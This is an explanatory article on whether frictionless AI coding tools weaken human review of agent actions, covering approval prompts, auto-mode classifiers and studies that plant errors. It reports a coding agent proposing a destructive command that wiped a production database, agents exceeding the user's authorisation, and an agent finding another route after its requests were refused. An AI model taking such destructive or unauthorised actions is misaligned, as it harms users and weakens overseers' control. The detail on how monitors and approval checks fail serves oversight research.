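# Does lowering friction in AI tools erode human review of their outputs?

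## What do friction and review mean, and how is review measured?

AI coding agents are programs that write software on a user's behalf. They read files, edit code and run commands on the user's computer, and many ask for permission before running certain commands. These requests, called approval prompts, are one of many safeguards that rely on a person inspecting what an AI system produces. Toolmakers also try to make their products fast and convenient by removing friction, which is the time, effort or number of steps that an interface puts between a person and a result. Researchers and toolmakers disagree about whether removing friction undermines human inspection.

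Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, shows a typical prompt. The screen displays the command `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, and asks "Do you want to proceed?" The user can approve the command, approve it and stop being asked about commands of that form, approve it and switch to a mode in which software does the approving, or refuse.

On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, faced a more dangerous command. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases according to a file listing what exists. The agent was removing accidental duplicates one at a time, then proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything on the list at once, saying this would be cleaner. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) that this looked logical, and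 the command ran. But the agent had earlier unpacked an archive, which replaced the list of duplicates with a list of the live systems. The command deleted the course platform's database, including two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups. Amazon's cloud service found a hidden copy and restored it 24 hours later.

Grigorev had switched off the formal prompts, according to *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Rootly's interview about the accident. A prompt might have saved the database, but Grigorev had seen the proposal and agreed with it, and nobody had looked at the list. Grigorev now has the agent produce a plan of the changes, reads it, and runs the commands by hand.

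### Two views of the same prompt

Many researchers would blame convenience for overreliance, which means following an AI output when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists "frictionless interfaces" among the causes, because a smooth interface can signal that oversight is impossible or unnecessary. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls "zero-friction" design a commercial dogma that exploits people's reluctance to think hard. It classifies 1,223 research papers and finds that the frictionless approach still held 67.3% of the field in early 2026, but a classification of papers can't show whether users check less. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls for developers to add "strategic friction", for instance by having people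 record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.

The companies that build the agents say the repeated approval prompts are themselves the problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who are asked too often stop paying attention to what they approve. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) argues that approval friction harms security because frustrated users switch to a mode with no enforced limits, write permission rules that are far too broad, or, out of fatigue or lack of expertise, approve commands they don't understand. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, about the company's own coding agent, says that low-risk everyday actions should be "frictionless" and that riskier ones should stop for review.

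The view suits both companies' business, since they sell these agents and an agent that stops less often gets more done, but that doesn't make it wrong. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with `python`, which is close to pre-approving everything. On the other side, Ibrahim and colleagues concede that empirical evidence of harm from overreliance on language models is thin, which they attribute partly to a lack of good measures.

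The two camps also agree more than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue too, citing Anthropic, and neither camp defends today's prompts as a way of getting people to check what they approve. They disagree about whether a better-designed obstacle would get people to check, or whether software should take over most of the approving.

### Three kinds of friction

Part of the trouble is that one word covers three different costs.

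Production friction is the effort of getting the AI to produce something, including the wait. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses "friction" only in this sense, defining it as a deliberate design element that makes an AI output slower or harder to access. In its experiment, 100 people answered multiple-choice questions with a language model's help. On certain topics, some participants had to press a second button before they could see the model's answer, and the button came with a reminder of how they had scored against the model. Those participants consulted the model less, and their accuracy barely changed. The experiment did not measure how closely participants examined the answers they saw.

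Acceptance friction is the effort needed to let an output take effect, such as a click, a delay or a required sign-off. In Claude Code, choosing "don't ask again" at the `npm test` prompt removes almost all of this friction. The tool saves a rule in the project's settings, and later commands of that form run without a prompt, including in future sessions.

Checking effort is the time and work needed to find out whether an output is right. A user can read `npm test` in a second, but the command runs whatever script the project has stored under that name, and an agent that edits files could have changed that script. To know what the command will do, the user has to open another file. A prompt asking the user to approve the command adds effort to accepting it but doesn't make checking it easier.

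Designers can directly reduce the effort of checking an AI tool's answer, but they can easily make the answer look more authoritative or complete by accident instead. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people use AI advice, distinguishes between cues that have these two effects. A link to the exact sentence in a source would make an answer easier to check, while a long, impressive bibliography may just persuade the reader that somebody has already checked it.

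One product change can reduce the effort of accepting an AI tool's output while increasing the effort of checking it. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several Claude Code plans, so that a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, answers most of the permission prompts. Acceptance friction for single commands fell to nearly nothing. The agent could also work for hours without stopping, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes customers whose engineers find finished work waiting for review in the morning. A person who used to see one command at a time now has a whole night's changes to review together, so each decision to accept covers more and takes more effort to check properly.

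### When checking is worth the trouble

A person gains by checking an output when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output contains an error, and d is the chance that checking would find an error if there is one. L is the loss that finding the error would avoid, and c is the effort of checking, in the same units as L.

The answer can vary widely, as two examples with invented numbers show. Suppose one routine command in a thousand is faulty, a quick look finds half of the faults, and a fault takes an hour to repair. Then p × d × L is 0.001 × 0.5 × 3,600 seconds, or 1.8 seconds, and a check that takes longer than that loses more time than it saves. Now suppose a command deletes servers, the chance of error is one in a hundred, reading the plan reveals nine errors in ten, and an error causes a day's outage. The product is about 13 minutes, and reading a plan takes much less.

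The inequality has no term for the click, because people have to click whether or not they read the command. Acceptance friction can therefore change checking only indirectly. It might alter what someone believes about p, which is the signalling effect that Ibrahim and colleagues describe. A forced wait might lower c, since there is nothing else to do in the meantime, while a long run of prompts might raise c by using up attention. Which of these effects occur, and how strongly, is an empirical question.

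Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a fuller version in which the worker also chooses how hard to check. For a worker who has handed a task to the AI, the net gain from checking with effort s is

(1 − p<sub>a</sub>) × [(b + ℓ) × p<sub>w</sub> − C<sub>w</sub>] × φ(s) − C<sub>v</sub>(s)

The first factor is the chance that the AI got the task wrong. The term in square brackets is the value of finding the error. It equals the sum of the benefit of success and the penalty for failure, multiplied by the chance that the worker then gets the task right, minus the cost of redoing it. φ(s) is the chance of detecting the error. It is zero without effort and rises more and more slowly as effort increases, while the checking cost C<sub>v</sub>(s) rises faster and faster. So even a diligent worker stops short of a complete check, and a worker who is poor at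 spotting errors may do best not to check at all.

That result doesn't require laziness or bias, so a skipped check is not necessarily a human failing. But the formula uses only the worker's own stakes. In the paper's illustrative settings, success instead of failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, and each unit of the worker's effort counts as only 0.3 units for the employer. A check can therefore be worthwhile for the employer even when it isn't worth the worker's effort.

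People also act on what they believe p to be. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, concludes from this that a reviewer who overrates the AI checks less and lets more errors through. It also offers a rule for deciding when review is unnecessary. To show that errors are rarer than some tolerable rate q, someone should first audit roughly 3/q outputs and find no errors. For a tolerable rate of 1%, that means auditing 300 outputs.

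### Measuring review

Review here means that a person examines an AI output closely enough to find an error and act on it. Approving an output without examining it is rubber-stamping. The difference matters legally because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. However, review and rubber-stamping can leave identical records.

Much of the evidence comes from code review. Programmers who share a codebase usually change it by opening a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before anyone merges it into the main version. It shows which lines would be added and removed. Reviewers can comment on particular lines, ask for changes or approve, and the platform records each step and when it happened. AI agents now open pull requests too, which gives researchers a large record of human decisions about AI work.

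The approval rate is the simplest measure to take from such a trail, but it can mislead badly because it doesn't show whether a reviewer rejected the right commands. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, 10 of them dangerous, and two reviewers each approve 97% of the total. One rejects all 10 dangerous commands and, out of excess caution, 20 safe ones. The other rejects 30 commands at random.

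| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 970 of 1,000 | 970 of 1,000 |
| Dangerous commands rejected | 10 of 10 | 0.3 of 10, on average |
| Safe commands rejected | 20 of 990 | 29.7 of 990, on average |
| Catch rate | 100% | 3% |

The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer rejects or corrects. A reviewer who chose at random would catch nothing about three times in four, while a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of outputs. So Anthropic's report that users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts is, by itself, consistent with both excellent review and no review.

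The solution is to count decisions about good and bad outputs separately. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this for AI recommendations, with one rate for accepting correct advice and another for accepting incorrect advice. It also counts only cases in which the person's first judgement differed from the AI's, because someone who reached the same answer alone could otherwise appear to have relied on the AI.

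Time spent looking at an output seems to be a better measure of review, but logs rarely record it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of how people review agents' pull requests, instead uses the hours between when a request is opened and when a review is submitted. This includes time spent on other things, so someone who waits hours and then approves in ten seconds appears slow and careful. The study found that reviewers approved more while taking longer, and suggests that a growing backlog may be the reason.

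Even when reviewers spend time looking at an output, they may not catch its errors. Huang and colleagues applied their model to one clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases, with and without AI help. They estimated that checking the AI took about 62% as long as making the diagnosis unaided and detected about 9% of the AI's errors. This illustrates how a slow check can find very few errors, but one clinician is weak evidence, and the exercise was meant to show how data could be used in the model.

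Comments and requests for changes show that a reviewer engaged with something, but they may concern a variable's name while a security hole goes unnoticed, and a reviewer is right to say nothing about good code. It is more useful to know where the reviewer looked. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as signal detection, in which the overseer searches for cues that something is wrong, and the cues must be both available and noticed. In *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it. All 16 errors that got through were in reviews where the reviewer never looked at such a line.

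Self-report is the weakest of the usual measures because people's impressions of how carefully they checked can differ from what they did. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment with three interventions against overreliance, in which some participants grew more confident after relying on the AI badly.

Measuring the catch rate requires outputs with known faults, so researchers plant them. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, the testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. One prompt in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor running the test recorded who approved it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors in everyday work too.

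Seeded errors can overstate detection, according to *Counting the Bandages*, because planted faults may be easier to spot than the faults an AI makes naturally. The study was meant to compare the two, but its AI drafter made no natural errors in 140 briefs. People also tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, so a tester who meets a fault in every twentieth item has an easier job than a developer who meets one in a thousand.

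## Do people check more when an AI answers slowly?

Product teams usually try to shorten response latency, the time between a request and the start of the AI's response. But Felicia Tan, who studies human-computer interaction at New York University, told the university's student newspaper, Washington Square News (2026), that it's "not good" when answers come "so fast that we don't read them".

That may be true, but no experiment has yet shown that people miss more errors in an AI's answers because the answers come quickly. Tan's experiment didn't measure missed errors. Two older studies with simpler software came closer to testing this, and their results depend heavily on what people could do while they waited.

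### Waiting for the first word

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people in the United States work with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half did creative tasks, such as inventing a slogan or writing the missing middle of an article. The others did advice tasks, such as improving a draft email to a friend who wants to become a full-time artist. Each person had the same wait before the first word of every answer, either 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The text then appeared bit by bit, at the same pace for everybody.

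The software logged each time someone sent a prompt, edited one, asked for a new answer, or copied or pasted text. The delay had no detectable effect on how often people did any of these things. The type of task mattered more. People sent an average of 6.2 prompts over three creative tasks and 5.1 over three advice tasks.

The delay did affect what people thought of the answers. On a seven-point scale, people rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds, even though the same model wrote all the answers. They also found the answers a little more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. Their trust in the answers didn't change detectably.

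The researchers asked the 140 participants who said they had noticed a delay how it had influenced them. About 45% said it made little or no difference, and about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Only five people, or about 4%, said they used the time productively, for instance by planning the next question or rereading the instructions. Another 9% said they had changed how they worked with the chatbot. Some double-checked its answers, while others put more into each prompt to avoid waiting again.

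The slower answers seemed better, and people went on using them in much the same way. The delay could even make people check less, because someone who finds an answer thoughtful has less reason to look for faults in it. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone caught an error. The researchers planted no mistakes, and it's hard to define a mistake in a slogan. The logs also didn't show how closely people read.

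Another reason not to expect much from this kind of delay is that a person waiting for the first word has nothing to check yet. At most, they can work out what a good answer would contain. Tan and colleagues suggest that learning tools could prompt people to do this during the pause. The 30-second wait that Buçinca and colleagues tested as deliberate friction also gives people time to think before they see the AI's suggestion.

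### Answers that appear all at once

Streaming gives people something to read while they wait. An accident on compar:IA, a French government website, shows how much streaming affects their judgement. Visitors to the site put a question to two anonymous AI models, compare the answers side by side and vote for the better one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the site's public records in *Worth the Wait?*.

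In March 2026, the site began storing recent answers to save money. When a visitor opened with a question that the same model had recently answered, the site chose at random whether to show a stored answer or have the model write a new one. The programmers meant the stored answers to appear gradually, as new ones did, but a bug shortened the pauses. Stored answers took a median of 0.3 seconds to arrive in full, compared with 4.3 seconds for new ones.

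This amounts to a randomised experiment, because chance decided which visitors saw an answer all at once. The share of stored answers varied between questions and over time, so Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same question and adjusted for the week. Within those comparisons, they found almost no difference between visitors who got stored answers and those who got new ones, and the stored and new answers were nearly the same length.

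When visitors chose between a stored answer and a new one, they picked the stored answer only 22% of the time. Among answers to the same question, appearing all at once lowered an answer's chance of being picked by 25.8 percentage points.

The wording of the stored answers can't explain the gap. Each had originally streamed to an earlier visitor, and 265 texts received votes that picked a winner in both forms. These texts won 57% of those votes when they streamed and 29% when they appeared at once. This second comparison was not randomised, since every text had to stream before the site could store it.

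Visitors could also attach labels to their votes. They were 7 points more likely to call the same text "incorrect" when it appeared at once, 12 points more likely to call it "superficial" and 23 points less likely to call it "complete".

People judged the instant answers more harshly, which is the opposite of what we would expect if Tan's worry were right. But this doesn't show that they checked the answers better. The wording was the same regardless of speed, so the instant answers were no less accurate, and a reader who becomes more critical of everything will reject good answers along with bad ones. We can't tell from the records which answers were wrong. Many of the questions were also very easy, such as the capital of France, so there may have been few errors to find.

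Stored answers probably got fewer thumbs-up partly because users saw them beside an answer that was still appearing. But when both answers were stored, each still got fewer thumbs-up than answers in pairs where both were new. The gap was 1.4 points, compared with 3.0 points for a stored answer beside a new one. So some of the effect would probably carry over to an ordinary chatbot that shows one answer at a time.

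Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Text that appears gradually may look as if more work went into it, much as customers of a travel site value the results more after watching it search. Or it may just be easier to follow than a block that appears all at once. The difference matters for review because streaming would help people read under the second explanation, but only make the answer seem better under the first. We can't tell from the votes which is right. The paper also cites an experiment by Jin and Gong in which people accepted AI responses more readily when the text appeared word by word than when it appeared line by line, but readier acceptance is hardly evidence of closer checking.

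### Streaming that takes longer

If people like watching an answer appear, they might like it even more when it appears slowly. This is hard to test with ordinary usage data because harder questions get longer answers, which take longer to write. Chen and colleagues used congestion to avoid this problem.

The researchers calculated how much longer each answer took than was usual for that model and amount of text, then measured how slow the same model had been for other visitors that day. Overloaded servers slow down everyone's answers, so the part of the delay that congestion predicts should have little to do with the question or the person asking it. The method assumes that busy days don't bring different visitors or change the answers themselves. Visitors seem to be similar on busy days, but the models wrote somewhat less reasoning text. When the researchers reran the analysis without adjusting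 for reasoning or length, slower answers still gained no votes.

In the main analysis, the estimated effect of doubling the wait ranged from a 5.4-point drop in the chance of winning to a 1.4-point rise. So although Tan's participants judged answers more favorably when the first word came late, that preference doesn't seem to extend to answers that take longer overall. However, the two studies changed different parts of the wait.

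Longer waits did make visitors less likely to ask a second question. Visitors asked one in 23% of 324,029 conversations, and doubling the wait lowered that rate by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came in the slowest fifth of conversations, where typical waits were around a minute or longer. In 4.4 million replies from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, Chen and colleagues similarly found that users were less likely to continue after congestion had slowed a reply.

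People can also treat slowness as a bad sign. Maastricht University's *A system's response time and its psychological consequences* describes nine studies, with 1,928 participants, in which people thought less of an algorithm's predictions about sales or sports, for example, when the predictions came slowly. According to Chen and colleagues, people think prediction is easy for an algorithm, so they give it no credit for taking longer. Slowness evidently makes errors seem more likely in some tasks and less likely in others, and this impression isn't necessarily related to whether the answer is right.

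### Experiments with right and wrong answers

*A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to addressing this question. Participants did simple visual recognition tasks with the help of an algorithm. The researchers varied how quickly it responded and looked at whether people followed good and bad algorithms differently.

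In the thesis *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, Park (2020) reports that when the algorithms responded slowly, people followed the good ones more and the bad ones "somewhat less". In interviews, participants said they had often used the wait to think about how they and the algorithm had each arrived at an estimate, and to compare the two.

This is better evidence than a rating of thoughtfulness. If slowness merely made an algorithm look impressive, people would have followed bad algorithms more as well. But the finding on overreliance, which matters most here, is qualified by "somewhat." People could also do the tasks by eye, so they had their own estimates to think about while they waited, whereas someone who asks an AI to write code in an unfamiliar language has no comparable estimate.

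*Now Check Your Input* (Gould, Cox and colleagues, 2016) describes a different experiment, which put the delay after the output and was inspired by a railway safety device. After a fatal crash at Welwyn Garden City in 1935, British railways introduced a device that made a signalman wind a handle for a couple of minutes before a dangerous manoeuvre. This gave him time to reconsider, as long as he wasn't distracted, for example by reading a newspaper.

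The digital version was a lockout, a short period in which a button doesn't work. Students copied six-digit numbers from a list and then had to confirm each one. In 16 of 240 trials, the software secretly swapped two digits before the student confirmed the number. The confirm button worked immediately for some students and only after 3 or 6 seconds for others.

| Lockout | Planted errors corrected | Students' own typing errors corrected |
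|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 51% |
| 3 seconds | 62% | 85% |
| 6 seconds | 65% | 77% |

A 3-second lockout nearly doubled the share of planted errors that students caught, and extending it to 6 seconds added very little. Each group had only 10 or 11 students, so the small differences between the 3-second and 6-second groups may be noise.

Gould and colleagues suspected that the lockout worked because the students were sitting in a bare cubicle with nothing else to do. So they repeated the task online with paid workers and lockouts of up to 10 seconds. Longer lockouts were still associated with fewer missed errors, but lockout length explained about 3% of the variation in misses, compared with 13% in the laboratory.

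Of the 195 workers whose results counted, 91 switched away from the task to another window or browser tab during a lockout at least once. The researchers' model predicts about two such switches per session with a 3-second lockout and about ten with a 9-second one. Longer lockouts also frustrated people more. The typical worker strongly agreed that they had used the wait to check, yet 49 of the 195 caught none of the planted errors.

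These people were checking numbers they had typed themselves, with the correct number still on the screen, so a check took a couple of seconds. A lockout that short wouldn't give anyone time to review a large pull request. A lockout long enough for that would also give people time to switch to something else, such as email, and the online result suggests that many would.

### Why a wait can make people think

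The theory behind lockouts comes from research on planning. O'Hara and Payne (1999), in *Planning and the user interface*, reasoned that people plan only as long as planning saves more effort than it takes. It makes sense to try things and see what happens when every move is quick and easy to undo, but to think first when every move takes a lot of time or effort.

In one experiment with sliding puzzles, researchers made it harder to undo a move, and in another they locked the interface after every move. Both changes led people to plan more and solve the puzzle in fewer moves. Lockouts had the same effect in a third experiment, which used an office-type task. Gould and colleagues describe one comparison in which people planned more carefully with a 7-second lockout than with a 3-second one.

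An even older experiment used much longer waits. Seven, Boehm and Watson (1971), in *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer*, gave 20 people a planning problem and locked 12 of them out of the computer after each set of results. People with a 5-minute lockout did better work in less total time than people with free access, while an 8-minute lockout was disruptive. The sample was too small to put much weight on the exact durations.

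These results don't transfer directly to checking, because planning happens before an action and checking happens after it. With AI tools, the most likely benefit of a delay is a better prompt. One of Tan's participants in the 20-second group reported putting as much information as possible into the prompt to avoid needing another. A better prompt might well reduce errors in the answer, but it wouldn't help the user catch the ones that remain.

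### Delay in the tools used for checking

Everything a player needs to solve a sliding puzzle is on the board, but a reviewer often has to open another file, run a test or look up a source. A delay in any of these steps makes checking harder.

Liu and Heer (2014) show in *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis* that even a half-second delay can matter. They asked 16 people with data analysis experience to explore two large datasets, one of mobile check-ins and one of American flights, using linked charts. Pointing at a bar in one chart highlighted the matching data in the others, normally within 20 milliseconds. For one dataset, the researchers secretly added half a second to highlighting, selecting, panning and zooming.

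People explored less of the data with the extra half-second delay. They also made observations, drew general conclusions and formed hypotheses less often. Those who had the delay in their first session even did worse in their second, which had no delay.

Liu and Heer didn't require participants to verify anything they said, so the experiment measured exploration rather than accuracy. Highlighting is also unusually sensitive to delay, because it normally feels continuous. Even so, looking at less of the evidence is serious for a reviewer, as the missed errors in *Counting the Bandages* showed.

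The cost-benefit inequality shows why it matters where a delay falls. In the earlier example with invented numbers, checking a routine command was worth 1.8 seconds of the user's time. Suppose the check means opening the script behind `npm test` and glancing at it, which takes 1.5 seconds, so it is just worth doing. If the editor takes an extra half second to open the file, the check takes 2 seconds and is no longer worthwhile. Now suppose the file opens promptly but the approve button stays locked for 3 seconds. The user has to wait anyway, so they lose nothing by glancing at the script, as long as they have nothing better to do.

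A chatbot's slow responses can both encourage and discourage checking. The delay gives people a pause before they can use an answer. But people also check answers by asking the chatbot where a figure came from or whether it is sure, and slow responses make each of these checks take longer. Chen and colleagues' finding about follow-up questions fits this, though their data don't show how many of those questions were checks.

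A direct test would randomly vary how fast an AI answers, plant errors in some of the answers and count how many errors people catch, preferably while they have other things to do. Tan and colleagues have published the software from their experiment, which controls the delay and logs what people do. Much of the setup is therefore done. Until someone runs such a test, Park's result is a reason to suspect that fast answers make people slightly worse at rejecting bad advice on simple tasks, but it isn't enough to support a general claim that people catch fewer errors when an AI answers faster.

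## Do people read the approval prompts that AI agents show them?

Many people approve these prompts without reading them properly. In the largest test so far, 86% of 1,053 paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Unlike the research on response speed, this test planted a fault and counted how many people caught it. However, it covered only one company's prompts, and the testers had nothing of their own at risk. People refused bad requests much more often in two smaller experiments, which had fewer prompts and a far higher share of bad requests.

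### From proposed action to approval

In Claude Code's Manual mode, each action goes through the following steps:

1. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command.
2. Claude Code compares the action with the user's permission rules, which can allow it, block it or require a prompt.
3. If no rule applies, Claude Code goes ahead with simple lookups, such as reading a file in the project. For most other actions, it stops and asks the user.
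4. If the user approves, the action runs and the agent uses the result to choose its next step. If the user refuses, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task.

A working day can bring dozens or hundreds of these decisions, according to Anthropic.

Auto mode changes the third step. Claude Code edits project files without asking, since users can review the edits later through version control, and it sends most commands and web requests to the classifier. Anthropic says the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't affect its decision. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks anything the first flagged.

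When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the approval prompts resume. Anthropic's documentation lists `terraform destroy`, the command that deleted Grigorev's database, among the actions the classifier blocks by default. To clear such a block, users have to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous.

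According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview that developers had to switch on. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. By November, new versions of Claude Code started interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, whether in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. Users can still switch to Manual mode with a keystroke.

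### Why people reject more plans than commands

In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic compared the 3% of prompts that users rejected with the 39% of plans they rejected in plan mode, where the agent studies a project and proposes a set of changes before making any.

Anthropic thinks many users approve commands by reflex. Vonk (2026) agrees in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, a developer's blog post, saying that people do read, "just not the same dialog a hundred times a day".

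But plans may need changes more often than commands do. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, whereas a plan has to anticipate what the user wants. If 39 in 100 plans and 3 in 100 commands needed changes, a user who reviewed everything perfectly would produce the same figures.

Rejecting a plan also differs from refusing a command because the plan screen lets users keep planning and tell Claude what to change, so many rejections may just be requests for another draft. Plans are also easier to judge, since someone who can't interpret a shell command can still see that a plan doesn't do what they asked. People who choose plan mode presumably want to review something.

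The commands that still require approval aren't a random sample either, because about half of the people who use Claude Code in a terminal have written rules that let some commands run without asking. So the comparison with plans doesn't show how many people read their prompts. The 39% does suggest that users don't automatically accept what the agent proposes.

### One dangerous command

The best way to test whether people read approval prompts is to plant a bad command in one and see if they approve it. Anthropic did this with the 1,053 testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the test instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of a prompt to show a bad command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

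Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that it allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

The testers would have added little as a second check after the classifier. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

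Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, although they look like approval fatigue. Even if every tester had kept up the rate from early in the session, 83% would have approved the dangerous command, compared with the 86% who did. Some testers may have arrived with a habit of clicking through prompts, though.

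Fatigue may not account for all of the decline, either. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

### How far the result carries

The testers had little reason to be careful, because they were working in somebody else's test environment. In the cost-benefit inequality, L, the loss that a check would avoid, was close to zero for them. A developer whose own database is at risk has much more to lose. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. They also met a dangerous command once in a session, which is probably much more often than most developers do.

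Each tester saw only one planted command, so we also can't tell how the reading was divided among them. Perhaps about one tester in seven read every prompt and the others read none, or perhaps everyone read about one prompt in seven. A company could assign approvals to its careful readers only in the first case.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, on the kind of action it designed the classifier to block. The published results cover only dangerous commands, and a classifier that blocked everything would score 100% on those. In the March evaluation, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its employees' work, so it probably didn't get its high score by blocking everything.

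That evaluation also included 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of those misses, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. Asking Claude to clean up a pull request, for example, doesn't give it permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Some of the 52 cases came to light because an employee had refused the action, so at least some people catch real mistakes. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand.

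Data from real use also favours auto mode, but less clearly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. It had a model grade each session for harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The safety systems may also have flagged different kinds of sessions in each mode.

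The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader security claims, and would prefer to run agents where they can't reach any data or tools that could cause harm.

Michael and Roesner (2026) object to making users choose between constant permission requests and AI guardrails. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, they surveyed 21 permission systems and found that commercial agents tend to offer only these two options, and that users can't always control the guardrails. They want companies to work on permission rules that are precise, easy to set and strictly enforced.

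The study's biggest gap is that it had no group with fewer or better prompts. People did badly with the prompts they had, but that doesn't show they can't do the job. Later studies have looked at both kinds of change.

### What developers say they read

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer. About 48% of the 107 said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. Some said they look at just one part of the request, such as the file name (32%) or the command or title (25%).

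People usually decide how closely to read a request based on what it looks like. About 77% said they take more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% over requests they didn't expect. Several interviewees pay less attention when the agent is working in a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage. One interviewee also described approving requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

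This approach saves effort, but it only works if dangerous commands look dangerous. It also fits poorly with Anthropic's result, since most testers approved planted commands that were clearly dangerous. The testers either didn't look at the prompt long enough to notice the danger, or noticed it and didn't care.

The survey probably overstates how careful people are, because it relies on self-reports. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the real share is higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests kept looking similar.

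Salerno and colleagues therefore warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of what users want. Some tools try to learn from users' past decisions which actions they can approve automatically. If someone approved 50 similar requests because they were tired or in a hurry, such a tool will make approving those requests a permanent rule.

Users can't always tell whether an agent has respected a refusal. One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

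### What browser warnings teach

Web browsers had a similar problem long before AI agents did. People who often see warnings about sites that may be unsafe start to pay less attention to them, which psychologists call habituation. When a box always looks the same and the same click always closes it, people can respond to its shape without reading the words. Salerno and colleagues see the same pattern in their interviews about approval prompts.

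*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reviews some of this older research. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed that people tend to automatically accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate. But a large field study of browser warnings by Akhawe and Felt (2013) showed that how well a warning works depends strongly on its design. People who ignore one warning may therefore still pay attention to another, so the failure of today's approval prompts doesn't prove that all prompts will fail.

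However, a browser shows a warning only when something seems wrong, while an agent in Manual mode asks for approval to run `npm test` whether or not anything is wrong. A more striking design might make people look at the approval prompt, but they would still find nothing of interest nearly every time.

People may also stop reading because they have learned that the prompts are usually harmless. By the rule of thumb in *Counting the Bandages*, someone who has checked 50 commands and found no faults can be fairly confident that fewer than about 6% are faulty. That could explain some of the decline in Anthropic's test. A new design, such as a different colour, might make people look again if they had stopped noticing the prompt, but it wouldn't give those who had concluded that checking isn't worthwhile a reason to change their minds.

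### Prompts that show more

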